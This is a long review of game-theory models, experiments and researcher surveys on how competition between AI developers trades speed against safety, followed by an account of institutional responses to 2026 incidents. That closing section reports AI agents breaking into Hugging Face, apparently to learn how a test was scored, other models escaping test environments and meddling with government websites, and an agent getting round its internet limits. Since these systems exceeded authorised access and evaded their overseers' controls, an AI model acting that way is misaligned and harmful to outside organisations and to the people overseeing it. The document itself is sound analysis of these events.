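In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, bigger budgets always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of disaster depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety when there are few competitors, because developers can then spend more on safety as well as on capability. A subsidy or a supply of cheap chips could therefore lower the risk in a concentrated industry but raise it in a crowded one. The model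 also suggests that a public AI project that put safety before speed could encourage private developers to be more careful.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest that the heads of AI companies ask for regulation while investing billions in development because a rule that binds every company relieves each one of the pressure to take the same risks as its rivals. This explanation is plausible, but the same behaviour would also fit David Sacks's charge that Anthropic wants rules that favour it, so a request for regulation doesn't show which motive the companies have.

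### When companies slow down out of self-interest

In the models so far, each developer makes its main choice once, but real developers can watch each other and change course. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances steadily at a fraction $g$ of the companies' maximum speed. A disaster can happen only while the more capable company is ahead of safety knowledge, and it would permanently end both companies' profits. Until then, a year of progress at full speed raises a company's profits at a rate $\alpha$ and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate $\beta$.

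Suppose the two companies are level with each other and with safety knowledge, and getting ahead of safety knowledge would bring a constant yearly risk of disaster. If both race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow faster by $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$. If the yearly risk is lower than this, each would rather race, and no agreement to hold back can last. A company that slows down while its rival races gives up more growth, $(1-g)\alpha$. If the yearly risk is higher than that, slowing down is the better choice even against a rival that never does. If the risk is between these two values, each company holds back if it expects the other to hold back, and races if it expects the other to race.

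If $\alpha = 20\%$, $\beta = 12\%$ and safety knowledge advances at half the companies' top speed, the two cutoffs are 4% and 10% a year. Below 4% the companies race, between 4% and 10% either outcome can last, and above 10% racing is no longer stable.

These companies don't need altruism or a government to hold back, but they do so only when the danger to their own profits is large enough, because those are the only losses they count. At a 3% yearly risk of disaster they would still race, and over ten years the chance of disaster would reach 26%. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the companies also counted losses to society.

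Faster safety research reduces the danger, and companies lose less by holding back because they do not have to wait as long. If safety knowledge advanced at three quarters of top speed instead of half, the cutoffs in the example would fall to 2% and 5%. The model fixes the speed of safety research, so the companies cannot choose to spend more on it. If safety knowledge is already far behind, the leader never stops racing because it would lose too much by waiting. The model is therefore less reassuring to people who think the gap is already wide.

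*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model of an AGI race, a higher risk of catastrophe widens the conditions under which rivals deploy as quickly as possible, even though they expect to lose by it. The paper calls these conditions the "suicide region". The winner gains a great deal and those who come later gain little, so a rational nation prefers a slim chance of survival as the leader to "the certain doom of the follower". In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a company that falls behind still earns money, and the leader can pause and start again. Fear of disaster is much more likely to slow a race if those who finish second still gain substantially.

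Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that keep new models to themselves before deploying them. During this delay, a company can race without its rival noticing. If the delay is one year and safety advances at half of top speed, the company gains a lead equal to half a year's progress at full speed before its rival can respond. At intermediate levels of danger, restraint lasts only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators working inside the companies could help by revealing capabilities early.

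The newer model appears to contradict the older one's finding that knowledge of a rival's capabilities is harmful. In the older model, each team chooses once and uses that knowledge to decide how much risk it has to take. In the newer one, companies can respond when a rival speeds up, and the threat of a race helps to prevent one. This seems closer to the situation of today's developers, which release new AI systems every few months. The newer model gives some support to monitoring, but only if companies can react before a hidden lead becomes decisive.

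### Impatience, shared danger and the prize

If competition makes developers hurry, it matters which part of competition is responsible, because different policies would address different causes. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates three reasons for hurrying:

- Developers are impatient, so they value money now more than money later.
- The danger is shared. A catastrophe at one developer ruins all of them, but each counts only its own part of the loss.
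- There is a contest. Arriving earlier raises a developer's chance of winning the largest commercial prize.

The model covers three developers' progress from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to capability research. Another 5% always goes to safety research, and the rest goes to customers. Slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to build up but also means more months of living with dangerous systems.

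A developer accepts another month of delay if the month removes enough danger. For $N$ racing developers, the minimum is

$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

Here $r$ is the monthly discount rate, $\kappa$ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and $\pi$ is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain. The discount rate is multiplied by $N$ because each developer counts only one $N$th of the danger its own delay would remove. With $N=3$, $r=0.25\%$, $\kappa=0.075$ and $\pi=0.5$, the minimum is about 8.3%. Impatience accounts for 0.25 percentage points of this, shared danger for 0.5 and the contest for 7.5.

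These percentages measure a cut in accumulated danger. If the chance of getting through the whole period without catastrophe is 25%, an 8.3% cut raises it to about 27%. A common rule that served all three developers' interests would accept a month's delay for a cut of only 0.25%, which raises the chance of survival from 25% to 25.06%. The difference leads to very different outcomes:

| Case in Gan's model | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
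|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Arriving early no longer helps to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets the speed | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The 75% is an assumption that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan describes the calculations as a scenario. Gan also assumed that racing developers choose a 50% share for capability research, and set $\kappa$, how strongly an early arrival improves a developer's odds, to produce that share rather than measuring it. The calculations therefore attribute to the contest any part of the share that impatience and shared danger do not explain.

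Gan's headline result is that removing the contest closes over 90% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, but this figure depends heavily on which change is calculated first. If developers first take into account all the danger that their own research adds, the risk falls from 75% to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39% of the original gap. The average over the two orders is 65%, or 44% if the assumed catastrophe risk is 25% instead of 75%.

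The contest accounts for even less of the hurry as the assumed danger falls. At a risk of about 11.8%, impatience and shared danger alone would make the developers choose 50%. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk of catastrophe were 5% to 10%. The surveys did not cover this particular period, and Gan argues that the risk during it should be higher. Still, people who accept such estimates cannot use this model to show that the contest is the main problem.

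Some of the policy results depend less on exact numbers. If one developer alone slows to the common rule's pace, its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%, compared with 6% under the common rule. UChicago Harris reports that credible restraint by one company should lead its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's calculation they do, but far too little to replace a rule for everyone.

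Devoting more computing power to safety would also reduce the risk less than one might hope. If every developer had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, the racing developers would raise the share for capability research from 50% to 75% by taking computing power away from customers, and the risk would fall only to 53.6%. Gan applies this result to the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed. The model cannot show how well the audits will work. It also leaves out income from customers, which would make developers less willing to take computing power away from them.

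In the model, developers would also slow to the common rule's pace if they all published every capability finding immediately, because none could get ahead and each would bear the full danger of its own research. In practice, developers publish late and leave things out, and publication also helps foreign rivals, which the model does not include. If developers published a finished AI model's weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) but kept their next project secret, much of the race would remain.

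### Who should give up computing power for safety

A rule that requires more safety research also has to specify, at least implicitly, what developers should do less of. Gan compares taking the extra computing power for safety from customers with taking it from capability research, in the same paper on computing power that supplied the estimates for Anthropic. The starting point is again 50% for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers.

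Suppose the share of computing used for safety doubles to 10%. If the extra computing is taken from customers, new models arrive on schedule, but customers have less computing power in the meantime. If it is taken from capability research, that research loses 10% of its computing, but progress slows by about 5% at first, because in this model quadrupling research computing only doubles the speed of research. Safety researchers then have more time before each new level of capability, but customers wait longer for better models, and people are exposed for longer to the dangers of the existing ones.

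Whether the computing power should come from customers alone or also from capability research depends mostly on what happens once the developers have finished. They then no longer need capability research, and if customers could use all the computing power this frees, their share would jump from 45% to 95%. Taking computing power from capability research would delay that large benefit, so customers should give up some service now instead. If the freed chips were unsuitable for serving customers, less would be lost by delay, and capability research should contribute as well. In the baseline, it should contribute if customers' share after completion would be below 63.5%.

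The answer also depends on how much computing power already goes to research. Gan finds that when research takes more than about 64%, capability research is the cheaper source even if customers could use everything it frees. Anthropic could be above or below that threshold. The earlier estimates suggest that at least 62% to 73% of its computing spending went to something other than serving paying customers, but not all of that was research.

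Gan also recommends spending more on safety research at the beginning, because early safety knowledge protects against every later danger. With a budget equal to about two months of customer service, taking resources only from that service and concentrating the safety research early would cut the chance of catastrophe from an assumed 75% to 51%, or from an assumed 25% to 14%. These results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research. So at this budget, a regulator could get nearly all the available benefit without slowing frontier development, if the model is right about how quickly safety research reduces risk. A larger budget would take more from capability research, because each further cut in service hurts customers more.

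### Competition that rewards care

Competition can also encourage companies to spend more on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. In one example, the businesses are travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelled bookings. Such mistakes cost an agency money and damage its reputation. An agency that trains its chatbot to make fewer of them lowers its costs and can take business from the others.

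If the agencies maximised their combined profit, they would spend less on safety, because they would not count business taken from one another as a gain. Competition therefore generally leads them to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. Tsoy compares competing agencies with this combined-profit benchmark, so the result does not show that adding rivals always raises safety spending.

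The developer that supplies the model, however, may spend too little on safety, because its safety work helps all the agencies but they pay it for only part of the benefit. Frontier AI companies are suppliers of this kind, which makes the result less reassuring. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that more training data can reduce. Agencies can count the customers angered by such errors, but the market has no similar record for a disaster that has never happened.

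Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can make companies release AI systems too early or too late. In their model, two companies each choose between releasing a system now and testing it first. The first to release gets a larger share of the market, which can lead both to release too early. But release also reveals whether the system is safe, and if the two systems are similar, the second company can learn from the first one's experience. Each may then wait for the other to take the risk, even when their combined profit would be higher if both released immediately.

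As the probability that the systems are unsafe rises, the companies first release too early, then wait for each other, and finally don't want to release at all. Fudenberg and Koh also find that greater danger can restrain rivals. But Choi and colleagues assume that a company can withdraw an unsafe system after one period, so it does no further harm. That is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad advice, but not for a system that has escaped human control, because it might be impossible to withdraw.

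Their model also yields a useful test of whether a single company without rivals would hurry too much. Such a company ignores some of the harm to others, but it also ignores some of the benefit. Its timing matches society's interest if these two omissions are in proportion:

$$\frac{\text{harm to society} - \text{the company's liability}}{\text{the company's liability}} = \frac{\text{customers' gain beyond what they pay}}{\text{the company's profit}}$$

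The company in the earlier example would bear $40 million of $300 million in expected harm, so the left side is 260/40, or 6.5. Suppose three more months of sales would earn it $100 million in profit. Its incentives would then be right if customers gained $650 million beyond what they paid. It would be too ready to release if they gained less and too cautious if they gained more. Defenders of speed can therefore accept that AI companies don't bear most of the harm from accidents and still deny that the companies move too fast. But they have to show that the benefits to outsiders are large enough, and even then rivalry could cause a premature release.

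### What waiting costs

*Existential Risk and Growth* (2026), by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, makes a related argument for speed. As Gan summarises it, the paper shows that faster technological development can lower the total risk when stagnation is not safe. The argument depends on the difference between what Gan calls state risk and step risk. State risk is the danger of having a technology, and it grows with every month that people spend at a dangerous stage. Step risk comes with each advance, however long the advance takes.

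Suppose the world has a 2% yearly risk of disaster until somebody discovers a reliable safeguard. If the discovery is 20 years away at the present pace, the total risk is 33%. If all technology advances twice as fast, the discovery comes after ten years, and the total risk is 18%. Doubling the pace does not make each technological step more dangerous if people are equally prepared for it. But if they have less time to prepare, each step may become more dangerous, which can cancel the benefit of speed.

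This argument supports faster technological progress in general more than faster AI capability research alone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat technology as a single quantity that advances faster or slower, while in Gan's model, developers can speed up safety research separately. If the safeguard depends mainly on safety research, doubling the pace of capability research may make matters worse.

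If advanced AI would cure diseases, delaying it would also mean more deaths. Gan cites Nick Bostrom's 2026 work among studies that compare the safety gained by waiting with the hazard of waiting. About 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Even if advanced AI could prevent every death, a month's delay would result in roughly five million deaths, or about 0.06% of the people now alive.

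Someone who counted only these deaths would accept another month of delay if it reduced the accumulated danger of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than 0.06%. At racing speed in Gan's model, a month's delay reduces the danger by 8.3% if the assumed risk is 75%, and by 1.7% if it is 25%. Under either assumption, deaths from delay alone do not justify racing. The case for waiting would be weaker if one also counted the illness and poverty that AI could relieve, and stronger if one counted the future generations that a catastrophe would prevent from existing.

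The comparison depends on whether waiting makes later systems safer. In Gan's baseline, safety knowledge grows steadily over time, even during a pause in capability research. Fudenberg and Koh make a similar assumption. When Gan removes safety learning from the model, slower progress only adds months of exposure, and even a common rule would not slow the developers down. Defenders of speed often say that safety researchers need more capable systems to study. If they are right, researchers learn less during a pause than these models assume, so a pause has smaller benefits and the same drawbacks. Some safety research can clearly continue during a pause, since researchers still understand existing systems poorly, but nobody has measured how much safer a month of that work makes the next system.

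## Experiments and surveys on how people weigh speed against safety

Race models assume that developers compare their payoffs and give up safety when a rival gets close. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had volunteers play such a race for money to see how people behave in it.

### A race for two pounds

They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and analysed the decisions of 338. The players' average age was about 28, and 44% came from South Africa. Each represented a company and competed with one other player. In every round, both chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved a player one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved a player one and a half steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last,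 so an average game had nine rounds.

The player who had gone further at the end won £2, and players who tied shared it. In each round, players also earned 2p each if both chose Safe and 4p each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 4.8p and the Safe player 1.2p.

Players who won or tied could lose all their earnings from the race if they had chosen Unsafe. The risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for those who had chosen it in every round, and half that for those who had chosen it in half the rounds. Losers did not face this risk. The table compares what each player could expect to earn in an average game with how often players chose Unsafe from the second round on.

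| Maximum risk | Earnings if both always choose Safe | Earnings if both always choose Unsafe | Actual share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £1.18 | £1.22 | 64% |
| 60% | £1.18 | £0.54 | 56% |
| 90% | £1.18 | £0.14 | 56% |

In the two riskier groups, both players would have done much better if neither had chosen Unsafe. But against a rival who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe choice was enough to win the whole prize. In a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 60%, that one choice would raise a player's expected earnings from £1.18 to £2.06 and cut the rival's to 17p. In the 10% group, two players who always chose Unsafe would earn slightly more than two who never did, so many of the Unsafe choices there were reasonable.

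Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance, and the results did not support them. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference. They also expected players' attitude to risk, measured by a choice between six coin-flip gambles, to predict how often players chose Unsafe, but it did not. They added the 10% group later, and its players chose Unsafe significantly more often than the others.

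The rival's last move predicted players' choices better than the players' own attitudes to risk did. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move as after a Safe one. A player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after a Safe move would therefore have about a 70% chance after an Unsafe move. This suggests that one player's restraint can also encourage restraint in a rival.

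The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by roughly a third, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again.

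Fernández Domingos and Han examined these patterns only after their predictions had failed, which makes chance findings more likely. Their planned analysis allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In that analysis, the effect of a rival's move was much smaller and fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057).

They also simulated a population in which players tend to copy strategies that earn more. At a maximum risk of 10%, the most successful players always chose Unsafe. At 60%, they started with Unsafe and then copied their rival, and at 90% they did the same but started with Safe. The simulation matched the volunteers' choices best when it included a lot of random behaviour.

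The experiment had no group of players who developed the technology alone, so it cannot show how much competition increased Unsafe choices. Earlier experiments on contests, which Fernández Domingos and Han review, found that people often take bigger risks when the winner gets most of the reward or when they are unlikely to win. The game also leaves out the risk to others that is central to the critics' argument, because Unsafe choices endangered only the player who made them.

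A £2 prize also can't show what a company would do with billions of dollars at stake, or what a government would do if it believed its security depended on winning. Their decisions pass through boards, lawyers, engineers and ministers, who may be more careful than a volunteer with two minutes to decide, but may also care much more about winning. The experiment offers modest evidence that ordinary people match a rival's risks even if they have no particular taste for risk. The Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, helped fund it.

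### Exercises with officials

Officials have taken part in tabletop exercises, in which players discuss how to handle an imagined crisis. The one that most resembles a race is Intelligence Rising, in which players represent the United States, China and AI developers trying to build extremely powerful AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) sets out what the game's three lead facilitators learned from running it between 2020 and 2024. They concluded that AI can destabilise societies well before anyone builds extremely powerful AI, and that a few actors have most of the power to steer AI development because frontier models need so much computation. These are the facilitators' judgements, and the game's rules may have led players towards some of them.

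The research organisation RAND has run exercises on a larger scale. Its researcher Rich Girven counted 52 two-hour sessions on nine scenarios, whose players included policymakers, researchers and people from industry. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions about the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. The 119 participants included senior officials. According to a summary on the website ThinkTankWeekly, they thought that containing advanced AI capabilities was probably not feasible, and prioritised medical countermeasures and better threat detection.

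Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) asked 15 to 20 senior officials in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France to act as cabinet members in a simulated crisis (*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*).

These exercises involve people much closer to real decisions than the participants recruited through Prolific. But a crisis exercise usually begins after the dangerous capability exists, so players decide how to respond to it rather than how fast to develop it. Without a comparison group facing the same crisis under less competition, nobody can tell whether rivalry changed the players' decisions.

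### What AI researchers say they want

The largest regular survey of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. It ran the latest round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio, in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

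Of these researchers, 72% wanted more or much more AI safety research. The previous year's figure was 70%, so this was a settled view before the incidents of 2026. It supports the critics' claim that there is too little safety research, though only as the opinion of people who mostly work on other things. But respondents could ask for more without saying who should pay for it or what should be cut to make room for it. They also may not have had the control problem in mind. Asked about the next 30 years, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned that AI would make it easier to spread false information, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

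Respondents agreed much less about speed. AI Impacts asked which global rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. In the 2024 round, 34% chose a faster rate, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. The share who wanted much slower progress had risen from 5% to 9% in a year.

In 2023, AI Impacts asked AI researchers how fast they wanted AI to progress, telling them to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. Only 35% preferred to slow down, while 38% preferred to speed up. Fear of losing to a rival cannot easily explain these answers, because under that assumption slowing down would not let rivals get ahead. Many AI researchers evidently want faster progress for its own sake or for what they expect it to bring.

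A newer survey found more support for slowing down. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models, 15.7% wanted a temporary halt, and a quarter wanted to keep the current pace. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) also reports the main finding, that more than half favoured slowing or stopping.

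The surveys are too different to show whether support for slowing down rose from a third to more than half in two years. The events of 2026 may well have changed minds, but Cybernews asked about the most powerful models, while AI Impacts asked about AI progress in general. The samples also differed. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* explains that Cybernews included people who had only contributed to preprints, which don't need to be accepted by a journal or conference. Even in a random sample of 103 people, chance alone could move a figure near 55% by about ten points either way.

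Specialists in AI risk see competition as a danger. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, a method in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and may then revise their own. The experts put the chance that competitive dynamics would cause a catastrophe by 2030 at 16.6% if nobody took further measures, according to Qazinform's *What catastrophes could AI cause by 2030?*. A loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), a much lower threshold than human extinction. People who assess AI risks for a living probably take them more seriously than most AI researchers do.

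### Who answers, and to which question

Estimates of AI risk can depend heavily on who is surveyed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on people who attended an event about AI risk at Harvard University. Before it began, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment was between 40% and 60%. The AI researchers who answered a very similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. People who go to such an event are likely to be worried already.

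Selection can also distort a survey of researchers, though the direction is unclear. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. But worried researchers may be more willing to answer questions about extinction. In 2023 AI Impacts found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates, which is reassuring, though nobody knows the opinions of those who did not reply. Staff at frontier companies are probably under-represented because their employers publish less at the venues where AI Impacts got its names.

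The wording of a question can matter just as much. In the 2024 round, AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the median researcher gave an even chance by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead about the possibility of automating every occupation, the median researcher's date for an even chance was 2098. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the 56-year difference probably comes largely from how people read the questions.

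Answers about extinction changed less with wording. In 2023, AI Impacts asked four differently worded questions, and the median answer to each was at least 5%. But Portfolio reports that in another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern. These findings are compatible, since someone can give extinction a 10% chance when asked and still worry more about fraud or unemployment.

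The public seems more worried than the experts. In a 2025 Pew Research Center poll, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults. In that poll, 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too advanced for people to control, and 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. Yet 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

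In the spring of 2025, Gallup asked American adults more directly about the trade-off between speed and safety. It found that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. This is strong support for rules, but neither option mentioned China or any other rival, so officials who defend speed would say the question left out the main reason for it. Respondents also didn't have to give anything up when they answered, and few would lose money or a job if frontier AI arrived a year later.

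### What company researchers say about pressure

In 2026, Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, recorded interviews with current and former staff of frontier AI companies. The interviewees said AI companies celebrated employees who build new models more than those who urge caution, according to *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risks*, a Reuters story in The Standard. One OpenAI alignment engineer described the companies as racing each other "kind of blindfolded".

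These interviews are useful because they describe rewards inside companies, which budgets and share prices cannot show. But they are a poor guide to what most employees think. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade found interviewees through its own contacts and had released 12 of its 22 interviews. Palisade acknowledges that members of safety teams are over-represented. A survey asking a random sample of staff how often a deadline had cut short a test would be much stronger evidence.

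Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks companies exaggerate how much rivalry limits their choices. He told Reuters that a company doing something very dangerous "should just slow down". He believes that companies choose to race and that the rewards for speed do not excuse them.

### The case that the control problem is overstated

Researchers disagree about the danger so widely that an average of their answers means little. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania notes that a quarter of researchers in the December 2024 survey put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more. Hanania concludes that outsiders have no consensus to defer to.

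The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and argue that nobody has a sound basis for such probabilities, because there are no past cases to count and no theory from which to calculate them. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they reject the idea that AI is about to become a separate, uncontrollable power. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world profoundly, but over decades.

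They argue that a new method changes how people live only after someone turns it into a product and organisations adopt it and reorganise their work around it. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had redesigned the buildings and the flow of work, which took about 40 years. Hospitals and other organisations where errors can kill adopt new software especially slowly. If AI spreads in the same way, society has time to notice problems and correct them.

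Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can control an AI system without first making its goals perfect. Engineers can limit its permissions, monitor it, and build in automatic cut-offs, as they do with other systems they don't fully trust. However intelligent a system is, it has little power unless people give it access to money, machines or networks. If a system misunderstands its instructions in a dangerous way, people are likely to notice this in minor tasks before they trust it with important ones.

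They therefore prefer resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, to policies that slow research or restrict access to powerful models. They argue that a model asked to write a convincing email cannot distinguish a salesman from a fraudster, so email filters are a better place to stop fraud. They also argue that restricting AI to a few trusted companies would concentrate power, and that if a model leaked anyway, society would have built few defences. The officials and experts in RAND's virus exercise reached a similar conclusion about containment. Researchers' worries also fit this view fairly well. In the Cybernews survey, 37.9% named malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years, and more chose economic and political effects than misaligned AI.

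Critics reply that the most dangerous stage may come before the slow process of adoption begins. A developer gives a new model tools and computing power to train and test it, before any hospital or ministry adopts it. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 supports this objection. The agents were still under evaluation at OpenAI, and nobody had decided to give them access to Hugging Face's systems, so slow adoption did not protect the company.

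The incident also fits parts of Narayanan and Kapoor's account. People stopped the agents and investigated what had happened, and society had a chance to learn from a failure it could survive. Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. If so, better use of ordinary security may achieve a great deal. But as the UN's scientific panel pointed out, stopping these agents does not show that the same methods would stop much more capable ones. The incident is therefore better evidence against relying on slow adoption than against relying on external controls.

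Critics also object that resilience takes time to build. Hospitals cannot stock treatments overnight, and software companies need months or years to repair old systems. If AI capabilities improve faster than defences, the argument for resilience becomes partly an argument for pacing development. Resilience also does not address a disaster from which people could not recover. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such a disaster speculative, and the incidents of 2026 have not shown it to be likely.

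Even if they are right, the rewards for speed could leave important work undone. A company that pays for better email filters or vaccines protects many people who will never be its customers, so it has little reason to spend as much as is needed. Resilience also competes for government money with programmes aimed at faster progress, such as the Genesis Mission.

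## What institutions did when systems escaped their limits in 2026

Surveys and experiments can only suggest what people would do if an AI system escaped its limits. In 2026 several systems did, and companies, their employees and governments had to respond with a lot at stake. A response is better evidence of changed priorities if it required a sacrifice, was enforceable, and lasted after news coverage faded.

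### The break-in and later disclosures

In July 2026 AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI had been testing the agents' skill at cyberattacks, and on 20 July it found that they were probably responsible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, apparently to find out how the test was scored. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

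On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during faulty tests, the earliest in April. It disclosed a fourth incident in September and added in October that its agents had meddled with US government websites. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in one case a test model had submitted visa applications. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems.

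Paul Christiano, who was head of safety at the US government's AI testing unit until 2026 and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, thinks the Hugging Face attack followed nearly the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he names two missing escalations: the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome, and they were not trying to take over completely. Those are large differences, but developers had meant to seal these tests off from the outside world and had repeatedly failed, which is close to what the UN's scientific panel means by losing control.

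### What the companies paused

Five months before the break-in, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. The version without the pledge took effect on 24 February. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' race model behaves in much the same way, taking only as many precautions as its lead allows. Nobody outside Anthropic could have enforced the old pledge, since the company was free to delete it.

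In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks from AI that automates AI research. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model, and METR criticised the survey's small sample and the way it framed its questions.

After the break-in, both companies paused some of their work. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and reports by Axios, Press Trust of India and Reuters.

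| Decision | Made public | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning aimed at deployment | 18 August | The pause lasted two weeks |
| OpenAI holds back its largest planned training run | 18 August | The run restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic halts external cyber evaluations and pauses riskier training environments | 31 August | The training pause lasted several weeks |
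| OpenAI pauses other training and tool use for its most capable models | By 25 September | OpenAI would resume once it was confident in added safeguards |
| OpenAI shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | GPT-6 Astra remained its flagship |

In August OpenAI described its new safeguards as "guiding the pace of model development", but on 3 September, less than eight weeks after the break-in, it began to release GPT-6 Astra. Two days earlier it had said Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of ability in computer attacks under its own rules. However, the company restricted access to Astra's most dangerous abilities, which made the product less useful to some customers.

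Anthropic's pause in some training environments did not stop it from building more capable models. It released a new model on 1 September, the day after it wrote about the pause, and another three weeks later. It also kept training models it did not release. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, whose training runs finished in July, August–September and September–October.

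OpenAI went further in September. Press Trust of India traced the wider pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got round limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press connected the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI also gave up a planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

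This is the clearest case in 2026 of a developer withholding a product because it could not control it well enough. Customers could still pay for GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI gave up only the extra revenue the next model would have brought, plus any ground it lost to rivals. OpenAI alone would decide when its safeguards were good enough to resume training.

### Employees and executives ask for a slower pace

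Over the summer, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which called on governments to pace frontier AI development. They also addressed the competition their employers face, because in most of the race models a company that slows down alone achieves little. The letter was not binding, but it brought the idea of pacing to people who had mostly argued about whether to stop AI altogether or leave it alone.

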